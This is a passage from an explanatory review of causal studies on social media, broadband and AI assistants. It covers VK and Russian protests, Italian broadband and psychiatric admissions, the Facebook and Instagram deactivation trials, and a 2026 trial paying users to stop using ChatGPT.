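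This explanation is not fully convincing. Two nearly identical controls normally make each other's coefficients imprecise, but here both coefficients are precise and have opposite signs. VK had more users in cities close to St Petersburg relative to their distance from Moscow, which looks like a real geographical pattern. Adding noise would hide such a pattern whether or not it mattered. If the corrected regression is right, student numbers predict protests without predicting VK use, which would suggest they affected protests in some other way. The driving distances are a reasonable choice, but a result that depends on how researchers measure distance is weaker evidence than the 2020 paper seemed to offer.

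### Broadband and psychiatric admissions in Italy

*Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2022) uses hospital records to study mental health. The data cover everyone born between 1974 and 1995 who was admitted to an Italian hospital and diagnosed with a mental disorder between 2001 and 2013. Doctors made the diagnoses, so the results do not depend on how willing people are to report symptoms in a survey, but the data exclude people whose illness never led to a hospital stay.

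The instrument is a town's distance to a type of telephone exchange. A town could get broadband only if it had a fibre link to one of these exchanges, but their location did not affect internet access until broadband arrived, around 2001. The team tested whether admissions changed differently after 2001 in towns near an exchange, controlling for population and for separate trends by density, education, unemployment and other characteristics. The first stage was strong, with an F-statistic of 64.

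Across all ages, broadband had no significant effect on any of five types of disorder. Among people born between 1985 and 1995, who were 6 to 16 years old in 2001, the estimates were large:

| Effect of full broadband coverage, people born 1985–1995 (percentage points, standard error in brackets) | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | +37 (10) | +13 (9) |
| Drug abuse or addiction | +26 (8) | +14 (5) |
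| Eating disorder | −4 (4) | +26 (8) |
| Personality disorder, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | +52 (8) | +40 (8) |
| Sleep disorder | −3 (4) | +9 (5) |

These figures measure the change in the probability that a town had at least one such patient in a given year, not the change in a young person's risk. The team also found more self-harm and more compulsory admissions, which makes it less likely that broadband merely helped people recognise their symptoms and seek treatment.

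The size of the estimates is a reason for caution. The estimated effect on depression and anxiety among young males is 37 points, compared with 0.2 in the ordinary regression. Donati and colleagues suggest that broadband may have had an unusually large effect in the towns whose access depended on distance, and that the ordinary regression may be biased towards zero. But the method that gave the 37-point estimate also implies that broadband cut the probability of a sleep-disorder admission among women born between 1974 and 1984 by 18 points. This is very hard to believe, because only about 6% of towns had any sleep-disorder admission in a typical year, counting both sexes and all ages in the data.

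Another problem is that the younger group were children in 2001 and young adults by 2011, so their admissions would have risen everywhere as they reached the ages at which these disorders often begin. A large town is more likely than a village to go from no patients to at least one. If large towns also tend to be near exchanges, broadband could appear to have caused the rise in their admissions. The controls for population and density should remove part of this bias, and the results are similar but smaller in rural areas.

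The study's best defence is a test on towns that still had no broadband in 2005. If distance mattered for some reason other than broadband, it should have predicted changes in admissions in those towns too, and it did not. The test is less informative if those towns were mostly small, because few would have had any patients.

*Lost in the net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal, estimates the effect on the younger group at 0.08 SD and again finds no effect on the older one. People who got broadband before age 20 accounted for the harm. The estimate is close to the 0.085 SD found for Facebook, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because this study measured hospital diagnoses and the Facebook study measured students' self-reported symptoms.

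### Effects that appear only in whole populations

Some effects are almost impossible to detect by paying individuals to stop using a product. In the Russian cities that had protests, only about 0.4% of residents took part. A trial with 2,000 people in those cities would include about eight protesters, far too few to compare two groups. City-level data also include people who joined a protest because a friend had heard about it on VK.

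A product may also have an effect only once enough people use it. Enikolopov and colleagues found a relationship between VK use and protests only in cities where at least about a quarter of residents used VK. In larger cities, protests were also less common when users were split between VK and Facebook, perhaps because people on different networks find it harder to coordinate. A trial that removes a few users from a city of 100,000 barely changes the share of residents using a network or how users are split between networks.

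Regional studies can also follow people for much longer than deactivation experiments can. The Italian children grew up with broadband, and researchers could not have paid a random half of them to go without it for ten years.

### The bundled treatment

A limitation of using regional arrival is that the treatment includes everything that comes with the connection. 3G brought news, video, social media and messaging all at once, so Guriev and colleagues can estimate their combined effect but not their separate effects. They also warn against using 3G coverage as an instrument for having internet access at home. Many people already had a home connection and used the internet differently once it was on their phones, so researchers would wrongly attribute effects of mobile use to home access.

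Researchers can narrow down why 3G lowered approval of the government by studying places that got only part of what it offers. The older 2G networks carried calls and texts but allowed very little browsing, and their arrival did not reduce approval. In countries that censored the internet, 3G got more people online but had no effect on approval. Both results suggest that political content was responsible, although people in countries with censorship may also be afraid to criticise the government to an interviewer.

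The Italian study is less informative about the cause. Social media use was still limited in Italy during most of the period, so the harm, if real, probably came partly from something else online. It could have been games, forums, pornography or lost sleep, and hospital records don't show which. Even VK, a single product, combined messaging and protest groups with music and video.

### Conditions for a chatbot phase-in

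A similar study of chatbots would need them to arrive at different times in different places, which is rare because companies can release a chatbot to most of the world at once over existing internet connections. Exceptions include Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and AI features that companies launch country by country. Uneven uptake could substitute for uneven access, as it did with VK. People joined VK because their friends were on it, so a city with an early lead tended to keep it. Early differences in chatbot use might not last, because a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends have never tried it.

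Researchers would also need to know why some places got the chatbot first, and the reason would have to be specific to chatbots. Cable distance and lightning could no longer isolate the effect, because they affect every online service. A delay caused by a dispute over one company's licence would be better, provided the dispute was unrelated to residents' wellbeing or politics.

Evasion would have to be limited. People can get around a regional restriction by using a virtual private network, which hides their location, or by switching to a rival chatbot. If most of them do, the first stage shrinks, and the estimate becomes as unstable as the one for VK after the correction.

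Finally, someone must record outcomes by place and date, starting well before the chatbot arrives. Hospital admissions, election results and large repeated surveys do this in many countries. Researchers would also need data on chatbot use by place and date, which only the companies can measure directly. Without these data, researchers could estimate how a chatbot's arrival affected a region, but not how much people's behaviour had to change to produce that effect.

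## Paying people to leave social media

Deactivation trials remove a single product and leave the rest of the internet in place, which no study of broadband or 3G could do. But researchers learn only about volunteers, who quit the product for a few weeks while nearly everyone they know stays on it.

### The 2018 Facebook trial, step by step

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited through advertisements on Facebook. About 1.9 million users saw the advertisements, and 2,897 of them completed a first survey and entered the randomization. The survey covered well-being, news knowledge and political opinions, so the team could later adjust for each person's starting point.

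The team then measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would leave Facebook for four weeks. People who are simply asked to name a price may try to bargain, so the team used a procedure that makes it best to answer honestly. Each person states a price, and a computer makes an offer that does not depend on it. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person receives the full offer and has to leave. Otherwise, they keep their account and receive no payment.

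Suppose the least someone would accept to leave Facebook is $60. If they ask for $80 and the computer offers $70, they miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off. If they ask for $40 and the computer offers $50, they have to leave for $10 less than Facebook is worth to them. The median price in the trial was $100, and the mean was $180 because some people asked for far more.

The computer's offer also served as the random assignment. Almost everyone was offered either $102 or nothing. The 61% who had asked for less than $102 would leave Facebook if offered $102 and stay if offered nothing, so which of them left was random. These 1,661 people formed the main comparison. People who had asked for more stayed on Facebook whichever offer they received, so the trial could not measure how leaving would have affected them.

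The team checked compliance by regularly visiting participants' public profile pages, which disappear when an account is inactive. More than 90% of the paid group stayed off as agreed. The team asked about mood by text message during the four weeks and gave everyone a final survey after the election. Fewer than 2% of the 1,661 participants missed that survey, so attrition could not have differed much between the groups.

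Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People reported spending less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD on an index of several questions. They knew less about recent news (by 0.19 SD), and their political views were less polarized (by 0.16 SD).

Several weeks after the payments ended, the paid group still used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group and asked for less money to leave it again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the prices people name beforehand may overstate what they gain from Facebook. A price of $100 may partly reflect habit, or a mistaken idea of what four weeks without Facebook would be like.

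### The 2020 election trials

Some of the same economists ran a much larger version with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 presidential election. Meta paid for the study and employed some of its authors but had no power to block publication. The team ran two parallel trials, one with 19,857 Facebook users and one with 15,585 Instagram users. All participants used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week.

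The team randomly chose 27% of participants and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The other 73%, the control group, received $25 for staying off for only the first week. Meta deactivated the accounts itself and could see in its own records who logged back in. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for mood, and *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports those for politics.

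The control group was also paid to deactivate Facebook, but for just a week, so the two groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. If the control group had not deactivated, only the treatment group would have gone through the process and thought of itself as taking part in a study about quitting. People who had volunteered to leave for money and then heard that they would not be paid might also have dropped out.

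The week off should have had little direct effect on the controls' answers, because they got their accounts back on 30 September and the final survey, which began on 4 November, covered only the previous four weeks. However, the design measures the effect of five additional weeks away, not of six weeks compared with none. If a single week away has a lasting benefit, both groups received it, and comparing them does not measure it.

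During those five weeks, about 90% of the controls used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15 to 20% of the paid group. The team measured compliance by degree:

*compliance = 1 − (share of days the person used the platform ÷ control group's average share)*

Someone who never logged in has a compliance score of 1, and someone who logged in on 45% of days scores 0.5 if the control average is 90%. Being in the paid group raised compliance by 0.871 on Facebook and 0.893 on Instagram. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by these first-stage estimates gives the effect of complete abstention. The Facebook effect of 0.060 SD therefore corresponds to an intention-to-treat effect of about 0.052 SD (0.060 × 0.871). People who cut down count as partly complying only if they skip whole days, so someone who still looked at Facebook every day, but for half as long, would count as not having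 complied.

### A small improvement in mood

In the final survey, people reported how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, choosing from five answers between "never" and "all of the time". The index is the average of the three, with depression and anxiety reversed so that higher scores are better.

| Effect of staying off the platform (SD) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
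| Emotional state index | +0.060 (p < 0.001) | +0.041 (p = 0.016) |
| Happier | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Less depressed | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Less anxious | +0.028 | +0.024 |

The team had listed 61 outcomes in advance, most of them political, and some were likely to look significant by chance. They therefore also calculated q-values, which are p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The Facebook result was well below the team's threshold of 0.05 (q = 0.002), but the Instagram result was above it (q = 0.139), so the Instagram estimate is best treated as suggestive.

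Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness training, improves well-being by 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook achieved about 22% of that improvement, and leaving Instagram about 15%. After a social media post called the results "shocking", an article in Reason (2025) replied that the study had found little evidence that social media hurts its users. That is a fair response to the word "shocking", but it confuses the size of an effect with the strength of the evidence for it, since the evidence that Facebook slightly worsened its users' mood is strong.

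Effects can also be larger for some people, even when the average is small. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger adults. The team had not planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups were not quite significant (p = 0.062), so another trial would need to confirm these results.

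About 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample missed the final survey, and controls were about two percentage points more likely to miss it. To test how much this could matter, the team removed the happiest respondents from the paid group until its response rate matched the controls', and separately did the same with the unhappiest. Even the less favourable estimate showed a benefit from leaving Facebook. For Instagram, this was true of happiness but not of the full index.

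The trials also tested non-experimental methods. Allcott and colleagues used the same participants to estimate the effect of social media as most earlier research had, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and by following changes in the same person over time. Both methods produced errors in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The year-long surveys of AI companionship rely on similar comparisons.

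### Less news, and perhaps fewer false beliefs

In the 2020 trials, two kinds of political knowledge moved in opposite directions among people who left Facebook. An overall index that combined these with other kinds of knowledge fell by a non-significant 0.033 SD, which does not mean that Facebook made no difference.

People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. They were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They also seemed to become slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.042 SD, and were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The loss of news knowledge is well established, but the fall in false beliefs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.132). *The limited effects of social media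 use on misperceptions* describes the wider experimental evidence on this question as mixed.

The results for polarization differ between the two elections. In 2018, leaving Facebook brought Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on political issues 0.10 SD closer together. In 2020 it had no significant effect, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: a presidential campaign reaches people through so many other channels that losing one makes little difference, or the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2018 result may also have been partly due to chance, since that trial was more than ten times smaller than the 2020 one.

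Hostility towards the other party fell by about 0.03 SD on both platforms in 2020, which was not significant after correction. This hostility has risen in the United States by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. An effect of this size would matter if it built up year after year, but a five-week trial cannot show whether it does.

Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Voter turnout, measured by both the survey and official voting records, did not change, and neither did belief in the fairness of the election. People who left Facebook reported slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump relative to Joe Biden, but this result narrowly missed the team's threshold for statistical significance (q = 0.076).

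As in 2018, many participants did not fully return. From the end of the payments until late December, the paid groups spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the controls. They also trusted political information less if it came from the platform they had left, but not if it came from the other one.

### Combining the abstinence trials

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomized trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated improvements in well-being ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in one with 140, and the average, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combined a trial run during the 2022 French presidential election with earlier Facebook deactivation studies. The pooled estimate was 0.05 SD, statistically distinguishable from zero.

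Another review, published in *Scientific Reports*, concluded that giving up social media entirely makes people feel neither better nor worse, as Petrova (2026) reported in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*.

These conclusions are less far apart than they sound, because most of the trials are too small to tell an effect of 0.05 SD from zero. Across the seven earlier trials, the average confidence interval was 0.28 SD wide, or about 0.14 SD on either side of the estimate. A simple trial with two equal groups would need the following number of people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD:

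*2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 4,360*

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. The total is about 8,700 people, more than four times as many as in the largest of the seven trials. Surveying people both before and after the trial reduces the number needed, but not to 150.

Published estimates from small trials also tend to be too large. With 140 people, only a large estimate can be statistically significant, and researchers and journals may be more likely to publish significant results than null ones. An average of published trials can therefore be too high even if every team worked honestly. The 2020 estimates are more reliable than the 0.11 SD average, and suggest leaving one platform for a few weeks improves mood by around 0.05 SD.

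### Expectations and payment

Deactivation experiments can't use a placebo, because participants know whether they have left Facebook. Many have also heard that social media is bad for them. Some may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they think the researchers want them to. With an effect as small as 0.060 SD, even a slight bias of this kind would matter.

Participants' expectations could have affected how they reported their mood. The study partly addressed this by having the control group deactivate for a week, so both groups knew they were in a deactivation study. The three mood questions also came in the middle of a long survey about politics, so participants had less reason to guess that the team was studying happiness. But people who stayed away for six weeks may still have expected more benefit than people who stayed away for one. Allcott and colleagues think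 such effects were probably limited but say they cannot rule them out.

Participants' expectations are less likely to bias the results for news knowledge. A person who expects to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better, but expecting to know less about the news is unlikely to lower anyone's score on a news quiz. Questions with right and wrong answers are therefore a useful addition to any trial that cannot hide who is in which group.

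People who stayed off social media for six weeks also earned $125 more than the controls. Any direct effect of this money on mood was probably small, because participants earning $50,000 to $100,000 a year scored only 0.16 SD higher on emotional state than those earning less than $50,000. But a windfall may lift mood more than the same amount in salary, and the trial had no group that received the extra $125 without having to leave.

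### Where the time went

People who leave one app may open another. In the 2018 trial, participants said they had moved much of their time offline. In 2020, over a quarter of the Facebook group and a quarter of the Instagram group let researchers track their phones, and the records instead showed time moving to other apps.

| Effect on phone use (minutes per day) | Left Facebook | Left Instagram |
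|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform they left | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all apps together | −9 | about 0 |

People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. People who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The trials therefore compare Facebook or Instagram with whatever people use instead, and do not measure what happens when people spend less time on their phones.

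That comparison is relevant to somebody thinking of deleting a single app, but less useful for judging social media as a whole. If TikTok and YouTube harm mood as much as Instagram does, replacing Instagram with them will not improve mood, even though giving up all three might. Since leaving Instagram did not reduce total time on the phone, any improvement in mood must have come from something about Instagram itself, not from extra time offline.

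Participants could also keep using Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp, so they lost the feed but kept their private conversations with friends. Losing both might have made them lonelier.

### Five weeks and a price limit

Five weeks may be too short to show the full effect of leaving. Someone who stops using Facebook might need months to rebuild friendships offline, or to notice that they no longer hear about parties. The early weeks may also bring temporary restlessness. The five-week estimates could therefore be higher or lower than the long-term effects, and Allcott and colleagues limit their claims to the period they studied.

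The drop in later use is some evidence that leaving did not become unbearable with time. People who had found it miserable would probably have gone back to their old habits as soon as the payments stopped. But participants may only have lost the habit of checking, and the drop does not show how they would feel after a year.

Deactivation experiments also leave out people who won't quit for a modest payment. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users; 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 43,249 agreed to deactivate and completed enrolment, and 19,857 entered the main analysis. The study excluded anyone who needed more than $25 a week to deactivate, so the people most attached to Facebook are probably missing.

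Allcott and colleagues reply that most of the selection happened because few people click on any survey invitation, which has nothing to do with price. Their figures only partly support this. About 6% of those invited clicked, but only about 6% of those who clicked enrolled, so just as large a share dropped out at the second step. Some of these people may have lost interest or disliked the surveys, but others must have found $25 too little.

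The team weighted the sample to match the platform's users on characteristics such as race, education, political party and time spent on the platform. They also found that the benefit did not differ significantly between heavier and lighter users. If attachment to Facebook changed the effect a great deal, those groups would probably differ. This is reassuring about ordinary heavy users, but not about the small number of people who would refuse any reasonable payment.

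### Leaving alone and leaving together

Even a perfect deactivation trial could give a different answer from a perfect rollout study, because the two designs measure different things. A simple model shows why:

*outcome = a × own use + b × share of peers using*

Own use is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, so *a* is the effect of using the product yourself. The effect of other people's use is *b*, a spillover that reaches users and non-users alike. Suppose the outcome is well-being on a scale from 0 to 10, *a* is −0.1, *b* is −0.3, and 80% of students on a campus use the product. (All of these numbers are invented.)

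A student who uses the product is 0.34 points worse off than if it had never existed: 0.10 from their own use and 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8) from everyone else's. If researchers pay this student to leave, the 0.10 loss disappears but the 0.24 loss remains, because the other students still use the product. The trial therefore finds a gain of 0.10 points, which measures *a* but not *b*.

Suppose researchers had studied the product's arrival on the campus. Before it arrived, both terms were zero. Afterwards, average well-being is lower by 0.08 points because 80% of students use the product (0.8 × 0.1) and by another 0.24 points because their peers do. Both studies' results are correct, even though the rollout study finds a fall of 0.32 points, more than three times the effect in the trial.

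With other values, the two designs can even disagree about whether the product is harmful:

| Invented values | Effect of leaving alone | Effect of rollout to 80% of students |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = −0.1, *b* = −0.3 | +0.10 | −0.32 |
| *a* = −0.1, *b* = +0.3 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| *a* = +0.2, *b* = −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

In the second row, the product slightly harms each user but helps everyone through other people's use, perhaps because students who have it organise more events. Someone who saw only the trial's result might conclude that the campus would be better off without the product. In the third row, each student would have been better off if the product had never arrived. They keep using it because they would lose 0.20 points by leaving alone, and their peers would still use it.

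The real estimates are too imprecise to show how large *b* is for Facebook. The 2020 trial found a benefit of 0.060 SD from leaving, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09, and Facebook's arrival at colleges caused harm of 0.085 SD. These results don't establish that peers explain the difference, because the intervals overlap and the two studies measured different outcomes in different people, using versions of Facebook sixteen years apart.

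### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether real users are in the position described in the third row. In 2023 they surveyed more than 1,000 students at American colleges about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

The team began with the usual question of how much a student would need to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then described a large-scale deactivation, which they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Each student said how much they would need to be paid to leave if all the other participating students had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, the team asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have every participant deactivate, including themselves.

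| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the others are leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 to the average student who uses it. By the last measure, its existence costs that student $24. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. In the model's terms, the value of using the platform while others use it is *a*, and the value of the platform's existence to a user is *a* plus *b* times the share of peers using it. The difference between the two is the part due to other people:

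*TikTok: −24 − 55 = −$79*

*Instagram: −6 − 47 = −$53*

On average, then, students act as if being the only one without TikTok for four weeks would be $79 worse than nobody having it. When asked why they still used the platforms, they most often cited fear of missing out.

The middle question also reveals a weakness in the simple model. If *a* were a fixed number, students would ask for the same payment to leave whatever their peers did. In fact they asked for $16 less to leave TikTok when the others were leaving too, because the platform is less useful without them. A more accurate model would add a third term:

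*outcome = a × own use + b × share of peers using + c × own use × share of peers using*

A lone deactivation then measures *a* plus *c* times the share of peers who were using the product at the time. The same trial could therefore give a different result once the product becomes more or less popular, even if the product stays the same.

Students might have said they wanted everyone to leave only because they dislike technology companies or seeing people on their phones. To test this, the team ran the same experiment with navigation and map apps. Students placed a large positive value on having these apps exist, so the wording of the questions does not automatically produce a negative answer. Students might also have doubted that the large-scale deactivation would happen. In the Instagram survey, they gave it about a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely were more in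 favour of everyone leaving.

The main limitation is that Bursztyn and colleagues measured what students would pay, not how they felt once their classmates had left. Students may overestimate how much they would enjoy a campus without TikTok, just as participants in the 2018 trial seem to have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook.

A trap also cannot explain why people in the deactivation trials felt better. In a trap, a person who leaves while others stay is worse off, so nobody leaves. But the people who left Facebook while others stayed reported slightly better moods, even though most users would have needed a substantial payment to leave. Users may value things that questions about mood do not measure, such as news and contact with distant friends, or they may be wrong about what Facebook does for them.

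## Paying people to stop using AI assistants

In the summer of 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants for two weeks (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). These users became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person than a comparison group that gave up AI for one day. Most of them used ChatGPT for practical tasks such as writing and looking things up. People may therefore lose contact with others by using a chatbot for practical tasks, even if they never treat it as a friend. This concern differs from the one raised by the surveys of Character.AI users.

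According to Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Zhao chose this design because other researchers had already run experiments in which people start using AI. The team also wanted to know the effects of sustained use, because AI assistants were so common by the time it was planning its study.

### Fourteen days against one

The team screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To qualify, users had to name ChatGPT as their main AI assistant, have used it for at least a month, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. The team invited the 1,250 people who qualified, and 625 entered the trial.

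Participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical purposes. When they rated how often they used it for different purposes, 84% put productivity highest, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected.

The team grouped participants by how heavily they used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were, then randomly assigned people within each group. In total, 306 people were to abstain for fourteen days and 319 for one day. Everyone who complied earned a bonus at the same rate, $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one. Participants could also earn up to $22.25 for completing the surveys.

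The control group in this trial stops using AI assistants for one day, a design modeled on the one-week control group in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trials. This trial therefore measures the effect of thirteen additional days without AI assistants.

Participants answered a survey before the intervention and four more during it, along with eleven short daily surveys about their mood, work and social contact. Two weeks after the last of these, the team surveyed them again.

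### Less loneliness, no clear change in mood

Zhao and colleagues estimated each effect by comparing the two groups' average changes since the baseline survey.

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days off (SD) | p-value | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 | not adjusted |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
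| Daily surveys: social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 | none given |
| Daily surveys: time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 | none given |
| Daily surveys: time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 | none given |

The fall in loneliness would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

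The groups' average time spent socializing over the two weeks did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract lists it among the significant increases. The gap between the groups did widen significantly, by 0.024 SD a day, and the gap in the number of social interactions widened by 0.014 SD a day. People may need some days without AI before they change whom they talk to.

The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being, but it does not rule out a benefit as large as the one from leaving Facebook. At the later follow-up, for which the paper gives exact figures, the estimate for emotional state was +0.076 SD (p = 0.294). That implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to +0.22 SD, which includes the 0.06 SD found for Facebook.

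Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra socializing did not come at the expense of work, but they measured hours, and people who work the same hours without AI may get less done. The interval for the effect on hours runs from about −0.20 to +0.11 SD.

### Two weeks after AI came back

At the follow-up, when participants could use AI again, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD (p = 0.016, q = 0.047). Its members also reported feeling more competent (+0.18 SD, q = 0.022) and more in control of their choices (+0.18 SD, q = 0.050), although neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks.

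The effect did not necessarily grow from 0.10 to 0.16 SD. The 0.10 figure averages over all the surveys during the intervention, while the 0.16 figure comes from a single survey, with a different statistical model and fewer people. The interval for the 0.16 figure runs from about −0.30 to −0.03 SD and contains nearly all of the interval for the 0.10 figure.

Loneliness stayed lower once people had their chatbots back, perhaps because they kept a new habit of asking colleagues or went on using AI less. The trial's two measures of AI use do not match. People in the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time with AI than controls did (−0.43 SD, p < 0.001), but ChatGPT usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time.

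The records are imprecise, cover only ChatGPT and come from about half the original sample, so they could have missed a real reduction. Alternatively, after two weeks of being paid to avoid AI, people may have understated how much they used it. If so, they could also have given inaccurate answers about loneliness.

### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues consider two ways in which practical use of AI could affect a person's social life. It could help people finish tasks faster, leaving more time for friends. It could also replace conversations with other people, as when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother.

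The randomized results count against the first possibility, at least for this group, because if AI had been freeing time for friends, people who gave it up should have seen less of them. People may spend the time AI saves on other activities. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing data from American homes between 2021 and 2024 and estimates that adopting generative AI substantially increases leisure browsing and leaves the time spent on productive digital tasks unchanged.

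The randomized results also fit the second possibility, but they don't rule out others. Giving up AI increased reported contact with other people, but the main outcomes did not include how often participants asked anyone for help, so the results don't show that requests for help were the reason. People might have seen more of their friends because they were spending less time at a screen.

Two further analyses examine why loneliness was lower, but randomization does not protect either from confounding. One is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The team tested whether social contact one week into the intervention accounted for lower loneliness at the end. They estimated an indirect effect of −0.025 SD through time spent socializing (95% confidence interval −0.057 to −0.001) and, in a separate model, −0.054 SD through satisfaction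 with social interactions (−0.104 to −0.010).

The experiment randomly assigned people to give up AI, but not to socialize more, so something else could have affected both their socializing and their later loneliness. For example, a participant who has an old friend to stay in the first week will socialize more that week and may be less lonely the next, whether or not they gave up ChatGPT. In the analysis, this would appear as support for the mechanism. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so similar to loneliness that one can hardly count as the cause of the other. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it should be treated as such.

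For the other analysis, people in the fourteen-day group wrote at the end of the two weeks about how their social interactions had changed. The team used a language model to sort the answers into themes.

| Theme in the written answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Social interactions improved | 41.5% |
| Little or no change | 42.3% |
| Worse or mixed | 8.8% |
| Sought more interaction with others | 18.8% |
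| More free time or fewer distractions | 9.2% |
| More present and genuine in conversation | 8.5% |
| Turned to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI | 7.7% |

The last row is the proposed mechanism, and it is the rarest theme, at 7.7%. That is about 20 people if all 263 who finished the two weeks answered. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others may have done the same without mentioning it, so 7.7% probably underestimates how often it happened. But the table covers only people who had spent two weeks without AI, and the team had asked them about changes in their social lives, which tends to make people more likely to report some.

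The mechanism also implies that people who use AI more should gain more by stopping, since they would have to take more of their questions to somebody else. But the trial found no relationship between the reduction in loneliness and daily time spent on AI (p = 0.965). The reduction was larger among people with older accounts (p = 0.021), possibly because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. However, sign-up dates were not random, and people who signed up for ChatGPT early differ from later users in many other ways.

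Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to give up large language models for four working days and keep a diary. Several avoided asking other people for help because they expected to be a burden. One feared being seen as a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who asks others questions that they could easily look up. Even so, some did ask other people because they couldn't use AI, and two found human help more useful than a chatbot's.

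They also did many things that involved nobody else, such as going back to search engines, accepting rougher English in their emails, and putting tasks off until the study was over. With ten people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common any of this is, but it makes the mechanism believable. It also suggests that people who can't ask a chatbot often don't ask another person instead. Some of the extra socializing in the American trial could have come from delayed work, since someone who puts off a tedious job for a fortnight has more free evenings.

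The slang term also suggests a spillover. Asking a colleague for help is awkward when everybody else in the office asks ChatGPT, and it might be less awkward if everybody stopped. A trial that removes AI from scattered individuals can't measure this effect, and it doesn't count any benefit to the people they turn to for help.

### What the blocker missed

Facebook could deactivate an account and see who logged back in. AI assistants are harder to take away because people reach them through many companies and devices. Zhao and colleagues had participants install a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and everything under them. The extension also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which covers every device and so would show a message sent from a phone.

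Someone determined to use AI could still do so, because the extension could not detect Claude or Gemini in a phone app, any assistant in another browser, or a second ChatGPT account. Most people have an alternative available. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that American users of generative AI surveyed in March 2026 used an average of 2.6 different products.

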